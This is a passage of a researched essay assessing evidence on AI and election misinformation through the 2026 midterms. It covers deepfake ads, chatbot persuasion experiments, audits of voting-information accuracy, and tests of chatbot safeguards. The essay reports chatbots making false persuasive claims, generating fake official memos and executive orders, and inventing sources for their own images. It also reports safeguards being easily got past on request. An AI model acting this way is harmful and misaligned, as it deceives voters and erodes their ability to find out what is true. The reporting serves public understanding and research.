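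Other results are also hard to interpret. In a school board race near Columbus, Ohio, three men ran AI-made clips of their female opponents saying outrageous things, and the men lost, according to The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us*. In a Republican primary in Kentucky, AI ads attacked both Thomas Massie and Ed Gallrein, according to a local report that PolitiFact cited, so a deepfaked candidate would have won whether or not the ads changed any votes. A proper test would show an ad to randomly chosen voters, withhold it from others, and compare how the two groups voted.

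The claim that the ads worked has no better support. The Express Tribune (2026) reported in May that strategists and experts thought the ads appeared effective. It cited a 2025 study in the Journal of Creative Communications, which found that people struggle to identify deepfakes and that deepfakes affect their opinions. The study makes it plausible that the ads influenced voters, but it doesn't show that they changed any votes.

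Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, said in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that seeing a politician do something bad in a fake video can leave negative feelings even when the viewer knows it never happened. Disclaimers might help, though most of the AI ads in 2026 had none. The politics blog FiftyPlusOne describes an experiment by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation in which researchers put AI disclaimers on a mix of real and fake videos. Viewers trusted the labelled videos less and were less receptive to their message.

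### Elections outside the United States

A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a deepfake imitating a bulletin by RTÉ, the national broadcaster, showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. Marcus had feared this kind of counterfeit news report in 2023. Connolly had been leading in the polls, and she won with about 63% of the vote. The video may have cost her some votes, but with a margin that wide, it clearly did not decide the election.

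AI can also help a candidate without false claims, in ways that a search for fake news stories would miss. In Indonesia in 2024, Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of many human rights abuses, campaigned with likeable AI-made cartoon avatars of himself and won the presidency. Kapoor and Narayanan treated this as old-fashioned propaganda that would have cost very little without AI.

### What AI can do in a conversation

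The best evidence that AI can change political opinions comes from two sets of experiments published in December 2025. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025), Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a real election. In the American experiment of more than 2,300 people, a chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points. These effects were larger than researchers usually find for video ads.

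The chatbots persuaded mainly by offering facts and evidence, some of it false. In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Science, 2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues studied where this persuasiveness comes from. They tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in Britain, covering 707 political issues, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Extra training for persuasion increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made much less difference. The most persuasive models filled their answers with information, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

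This supports part of what Marcus told the Senate in 2023, that language models would create persuasive lies. It also counts against the claim that political persuasion never works. But Marcus said the models would do this on an unprecedented scale, and a propagandist would have to find the audience that an experiment supplies. The participants had agreed to take part, gave the chatbot their attention and heard no reply from the other side. In a social media feed, the same argument competes with everything else, and most people can scroll past it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were roughly 40% to 50% more persuasive than a short written message, so even someone who reads a post will probably be less affected by it than by a conversation.

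The effect of chatbot persuasion on an election depends on how many voters it reaches. Suppose a conversation with a chatbot changes the votes of 4 in every 100 people who have one. That is a generous assumption, since the experiments measured attitudes and intentions, not votes. If 1 voter in 100 has such a conversation, 4 votes in every 10,000 change. That could decide a very close race, but only if the other side had no chatbot of its own.

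### Two defences of the warning

One defence of Marcus is that people took the danger seriously and averted it. Before the 2024 election, 16 US states passed laws on AI in campaigns, and the Federal Communications Commission banned AI voices in robocalls within days of the fake Biden call. OpenAI and Meta said their tools had refused hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the candidates. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, told Tuquero he thought such efforts had mattered.

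Schiff's view is plausible for robocalls. The consultant behind the Biden call faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody repeated the tactic on a similar scale. The refused requests are weaker evidence, because many may have been jokes and a determined user could switch to other software. PolitiFact also got past the safeguards easily, getting Meta's AI to make images that supported the story about Haitians eating pets.

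The 2026 midterms offer a rough test of this defence, because some of the precautions had weakened. According to The Express Tribune, Meta and X had replaced professional fact-checking with notes written by users. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the Brennan Center's tests of popular chatbots, which ran between February and August 2026 and again in October. The chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but the researchers found significant flaws in the safeguards against fake images. Most of the chatbots could not recognise AI-made images, even their own.

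The supply of AI ads grew enormously under weaker precautions. Stronger precautions may have held supply down in 2024, but better video generators and bolder campaigns could explain the growth equally well. Nobody has demonstrated that the much larger supply of 2026 changed an election result, so we can't conclude from the growth that precautions had prevented harm.

The other defence is that the harm has yet to come. The Brennan Center took this view after 2024. Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues set out a more specific version in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Science, 2026). Marcus is one of its 22 authors, so the article develops his warning but doesn't independently confirm it. But his co-authors include David Rand and Gordon Pennycook, who also worked on the Nature experiments.

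A swarm, in their sense, is a large group of AI-run accounts that keep stable identities, draw on past exchanges and coordinate with little human help. The accounts can join communities, track which messages work and adjust. They mislead mainly by creating a false consensus, because a person who hears the same opinion from many apparently independent people may conclude that most people hold it.

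This is a better argument than the one Marcus made in 2022, because it addresses distribution. Accounts that make friends and hold conversations could build their own audience, and the December 2025 experiments suggest that AI persuades best in conversation. But the argument is based on what AI systems can do, and the article does not measure a swarm's effect on an election. The Iranian operators whom OpenAI exposed in October 2026 got little response to their batches of AI-written comments, although their operation was much cruder than the swarms the article describes.

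No election can refute the defence that the predicted harm has "not yet" happened unless that defence includes a date. Kapoor and Narayanan listed similar warnings that followed the releases of the language models GPT-2 in 2019 and LLaMA in 2023. Neither release led to the feared wave of political misinformation. Those failed warnings are only a limited reason to doubt the next one, because GPT-2 could not have run a convincing account for months. Researchers could test the swarm forecast by looking for coordinated accounts that attract replies and followers from real people, and then measuring whether those people change their minds.

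## Whether people can still find out what is true

Misinformation could do serious harm without changing an election if it left people unable to tell what to trust, and Marcus thought propagandists might achieve this. He also claimed that language models are inherently unreliable and poor at fighting misinformation. Researchers have tested both claims on chatbots that millions of people now use to look things up.

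### How often chatbots get facts wrong

Voting rules are a good test because election offices publish the right answers and a wrong one could keep someone from voting. Kevin Greene, a researcher at Princeton, audited answers from chatbots and Google's AI search summaries about when, where and how to vote, and who is eligible. The answers were accurate about 92 to 95% of the time, according to Bode and Groome's *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (2026), though some models refused to answer. Accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese.

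Other tests from 2026 produced worse results. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study that put real voters' questions to seven AI products. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that in the October data, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% of answers contained errors that could make someone miss a deadline or turn up on the wrong day. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested the free versions of six chatbots in June and rated only 71% of the English answers and 55% of the Spanish answers accurate and complete.

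Much of this gap arises because De la Fuente and colleagues also counted an answer as a failure if its core was correct but it left out something a voter needed, such as a required step. Without those cases, 12% of the English answers were outdated or wrong, close to the 13.9% in the October study. They also chose ten states partly because the rules there had changed recently or were in dispute, so outdated answers were more likely there than in the country as a whole.

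NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a much higher rate for January 2026, when 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. But NewsGuard's questions all concern falsehoods that are already spreading, and not all of the questions are honest. Dataconomy's *ai chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) describes three styles of prompt, which are neutral, assume the false claim is true, or try to get around the chatbot's safeguards. If NewsGuard used the three styles equally, a chatbot that failed every prompt of the third style and no others would have a failure rate of 33%, even though an honest user would never see an error.

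Each round also uses only ten claims, so the choice of claims can change the result a lot. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reported that the failure rate, which included refusals, fell from 40% to 25% in a month. The chatbots are unlikely to have improved that fast.

Refusals also make the long-term trend hard to interpret. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same period, refusals fell from 31% to zero, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Since NewsGuard counts every response as a repeated falsehood, a refusal or a debunking, the share of debunkings must also have risen, from 51% to 65%.

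Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) names web access as another cause of both changes. A chatbot that searches the web can find this year's registration deadline, but it can also find a propaganda site and repeat its claims.

The worst results came from *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated four chatbots' answers to questions about the news and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The most common problem was sourcing, such as a missing or misleading attribution, and 20% of answers had major problems with accuracy. News changes faster than voting rules, and the journalists judged sourcing and context as well as facts. Broadcasters also compete with chatbots for audiences, which is a reason to look at the 20% figure for accuracy before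 the 45% headline figure.

| Source | Questions | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bode and Groome, on Greene's audit | Voting rules and eligibility | Inaccurate answer | about 5–8% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues | Voting rules in ten states, in English | Outdated or inaccurate answer | 12% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues | The same questions | The above, or an incomplete or unclear answer | 29% |
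| Bot Mutiny, on the October study | Voting logistics | Outdated or inaccurate answer | 13.9% |
| NewsGuard | Ten false claims in the news | Repeating the claim | more than 28% |
| European Broadcasting Union and BBC | Current news | Any significant problem | 45% |

Marcus was right that language models would keep making mistakes. It is more doubtful that this unreliability is inherent, because it varies so much between products. On the same English questions, de la Fuente and colleagues rated 89% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 accurate and complete, but only 61% of those from Meta's Muse Spark. Many of the errors also weren't hallucinations. For example, a fifth of the English answers from DeepSeek, a Chinese model, relied on information from past elections, a problem that better searching could fix.

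Accuracy has probably improved too. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a test from early 2024 in which reviewers judged nearly half of Claude's answers inaccurate, and more than 60% of those from three other companies' models. The methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap between those figures and the 2026 figures is large. The weakness in Spanish has persisted. Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* describes an earlier test of five models, in which 52% of Spanish answers contained inaccurate information, compared with 43% of English ones.

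Few people relied on chatbots for information about the midterms, at least knowingly. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults in mid-October. About half of Americans use chatbots, but only 8% said they had used one for information about these elections. Most of that 8% asked about candidates or issues rather than voting logistics. If each had asked one question about logistics, and 5.9% of the answers had been misleading, about one adult in 200 would have received bad advice.

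AI search summaries probably reach many more people, because they appear without anyone asking for them. About 60% of Americans say they read them, according to de la Fuente and colleagues.

### Whether chatbots can fight falsehoods

The Brennan Center's 2026 study tested Marcus's second claim directly. The researchers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories, using material from the social media feeds of real election deniers. All six chatbots disputed every theory, even when the researchers kept pressing. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that this surprised him because chatbots tend to end up agreeing with the user.

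The details of the answers were less reliable. Half the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and a third contained a factual error. Ahmed writes that Claude correctly rejected the idea that bribing a single election worker could rig an election, but added that ballots are counted only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Norden said that many of the broken links among the citations led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

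Norden also pointed out that election conspiracy theories rarely change. Claims about rigged machines and fraudulent mail ballots come back at every election, so chatbots have plenty of rebuttals to draw on. A false claim about something that happened an hour ago is a harder test. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tried fairly recent falsehoods, asking chatbots 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since the previous December. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than ordinary search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

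The Brennan Center's results for images were much closer to what Marcus expected. Every AI tool the researchers tried produced some convincing fakes, including a memo on official letterhead reporting millions of ineligible voters. When the researchers showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic, most answered incorrectly, and some invented a photographer or a supposedly real event for an image they had generated themselves.

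The safeguards were easy to undo. The slower version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a label saying it was fictional, but the faster version removed the label on request. When the researchers repeated the tests in October, OpenAI had fixed this, and ChatGPT answered such requests with cartoons. Google's Gemini had stopped visibly watermarking its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, found real improvement at only one company.

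In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Science, 2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested whether an AI could talk people out of conspiracy theories. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Some then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic. Three rounds of conversation reduced belief by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Earlier attempts to debunk conspiracy theories had usually done little, perhaps because they couldn't answer each person's particular reasons.

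Conversations with a chatbot can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o discuss conspiracy theories with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about them. A version without safeguards raised belief when told to argue for a theory about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against one. The standard version was almost as effective at promoting the theories. But telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its ability to promote them, and a second, corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief. True claims seem to have some advantage here, provided that whoever runs the chatbot wants it to be accurate.

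A short verdict from an AI is much less effective than a conversation. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (PNAS, 2024), Matthew DeVerna and colleagues showed people ChatGPT's judgments of news headlines. ChatGPT recognised 90% of the false headlines, yet on average people became no better at telling true headlines from false ones. They believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when ChatGPT was unsure about them.

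Marcus's second claim was therefore wrong about text on familiar subjects but has held up well for images. Even where chatbots can help, someone who believes a conspiracy theory has to choose to discuss it with one, whereas the participants in these experiments were paid to do so.

### Trust and the liar's dividend

Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, that he worries more about the liar's dividend than about AI-made fakes fooling people. The liar's dividend is the advantage liars gain when they can dismiss real evidence as fake.

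*The Liar's Dividend* (Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, American Political Science Review, 2024) tested whether politicians gain by calling real evidence fake. In five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, people learned of a scandal involving a politician, and some then saw the politician dismiss the story as misinformation. The false denial raised support for the politician when people had read about the scandal, but did little or nothing when they had watched a video of it.

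So the dividend is real, but it worked for written reports, which people could fake long before AI. This partly supports Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument that the tactic doesn't depend on AI. The video result is less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers collected their data between 2020 and 2022, when few viewers had seen a convincing AI-made video. Someone who has watched a year of AI campaign advertisements may find it much easier to believe that a video is fake.

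Being reminded of fakes also lowers trust in real news, but it doesn't necessarily drive people away from it. For *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2025), Filipe Campante, Ruben Durante and colleagues worked with the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a large German newspaper, to show randomly chosen readers how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI-made ones. These readers became more worried about misinformation and trusted the news slightly less, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung. Yet their daily visits to the newspaper's site rose by 2.5% over the following days, and after five months their subscription cancellations were down by about a third.

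The researchers' explanation is that a reliable source becomes more valuable when reliable information is harder to find. This is nearly the opposite of the "firehose" theory Marcus relied on, in which confused people stop believing experts and institutions. But the participants already read a respected newspaper, so the experiment doesn't show how people with no trusted source would respond to the same lesson. Marcus had more reason to worry about those people.

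In Gallup's annual survey, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of trust in newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully, accurately and fairly fell from 40% in 2020 to 34% in 2022 and 28% in 2025. It fell six points in the two years before ChatGPT's release and six in the three years after, so the decline did not speed up. In September 2026, Walker described trust in politicians and institutions as still sinking.

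AI may still have contributed, but a national trend can't show how much because everyone lived through the same events. Politicians attacked the press throughout this period, and Republicans trust it far less than Democrats do. Norden blamed the loss of traditional gatekeepers and a president who repeats falsehoods about elections.

People can have low trust and still be able to find out what is true. NewsGuard surveys Americans each month about false claims in the news, and in the second half of 2025 an average of 46% believed at least one, according to beSpacific's *Nearly Half of Americans in 2025 Believed False Claims*. The figure reached 64% in July and August, when two especially viral claims were spreading. One was that Donald Trump had declared martial law, a rumour anyone could have started without AI. NewsGuard cautioned that such swings may reflect the appeal of particular claims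 more than any change in how gullible people are.

AI can make it harder to find out what is true. In July 2026, EU DisinfoLab described a British study in which nearly 1,000 people compared broadcast panellists' real answers with AI imitations. They rated the imitations as more authentic, although about half the imitations did not match what the panellist had said on air. People who can't judge authenticity for themselves have to rely on the source, which is what the German readers seem to have done.

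### What became of the four remedies

Marcus first wanted platforms to remove or label misleading AI content. Before the 2024 vote, technology companies signed an accord in Munich promising to protect elections from AI. By August 2026, Norden could no longer find the accord's website or any recent report on whether the companies were keeping to it. TikTok was planning to cut about 300 trust and safety jobs in Dublin and rely more on AI to moderate posts, according to EU DisinfoLab. Automated systems already made 97% of its removals, though that figure doesn't include anything they missed.

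Legal liability has not gone much further. Walker found almost no federal law on AI in campaigns, though many states require a disclosure on potentially deceptive advertisements. These rules apply to individual advertisements, whereas Marcus wanted something like libel law for people who produce falsehoods maliciously and in bulk. People can also dispute whether the rules apply. When Democrats in New York asked election officials to investigate an unlabelled AI advertisement by a Republican candidate for governor, the candidate said it was satire.

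Proof of origin has made the most legal progress. Since August 2, 2026, California's AI Transparency Act has required AI companies to embed data that labels the images their tools generate as AI-made. Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, found that most chatbots don't look for these labels, but that Gemini does and its answers improved. The law also lets each company use a format that other companies' tools can't read. It doesn't advance Marcus's proposal that users prove they are not bots, because it covers where images come from and not who runs an account.

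Marcus's last remedy was a new kind of AI that joined language models to databases and formal reasoning. Companies mostly gave their chatbots web search instead. De la Fuente and colleagues write that language models are now a primary tool for fact-checking on social media, but the models are still unreliable when a picture or video is new. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about a video of a fire in Glasgow. Grok misidentified it as an Iranian missile strike on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT also placed the fire in Tel Aviv and named an Israeli news outlet, a date and a street.
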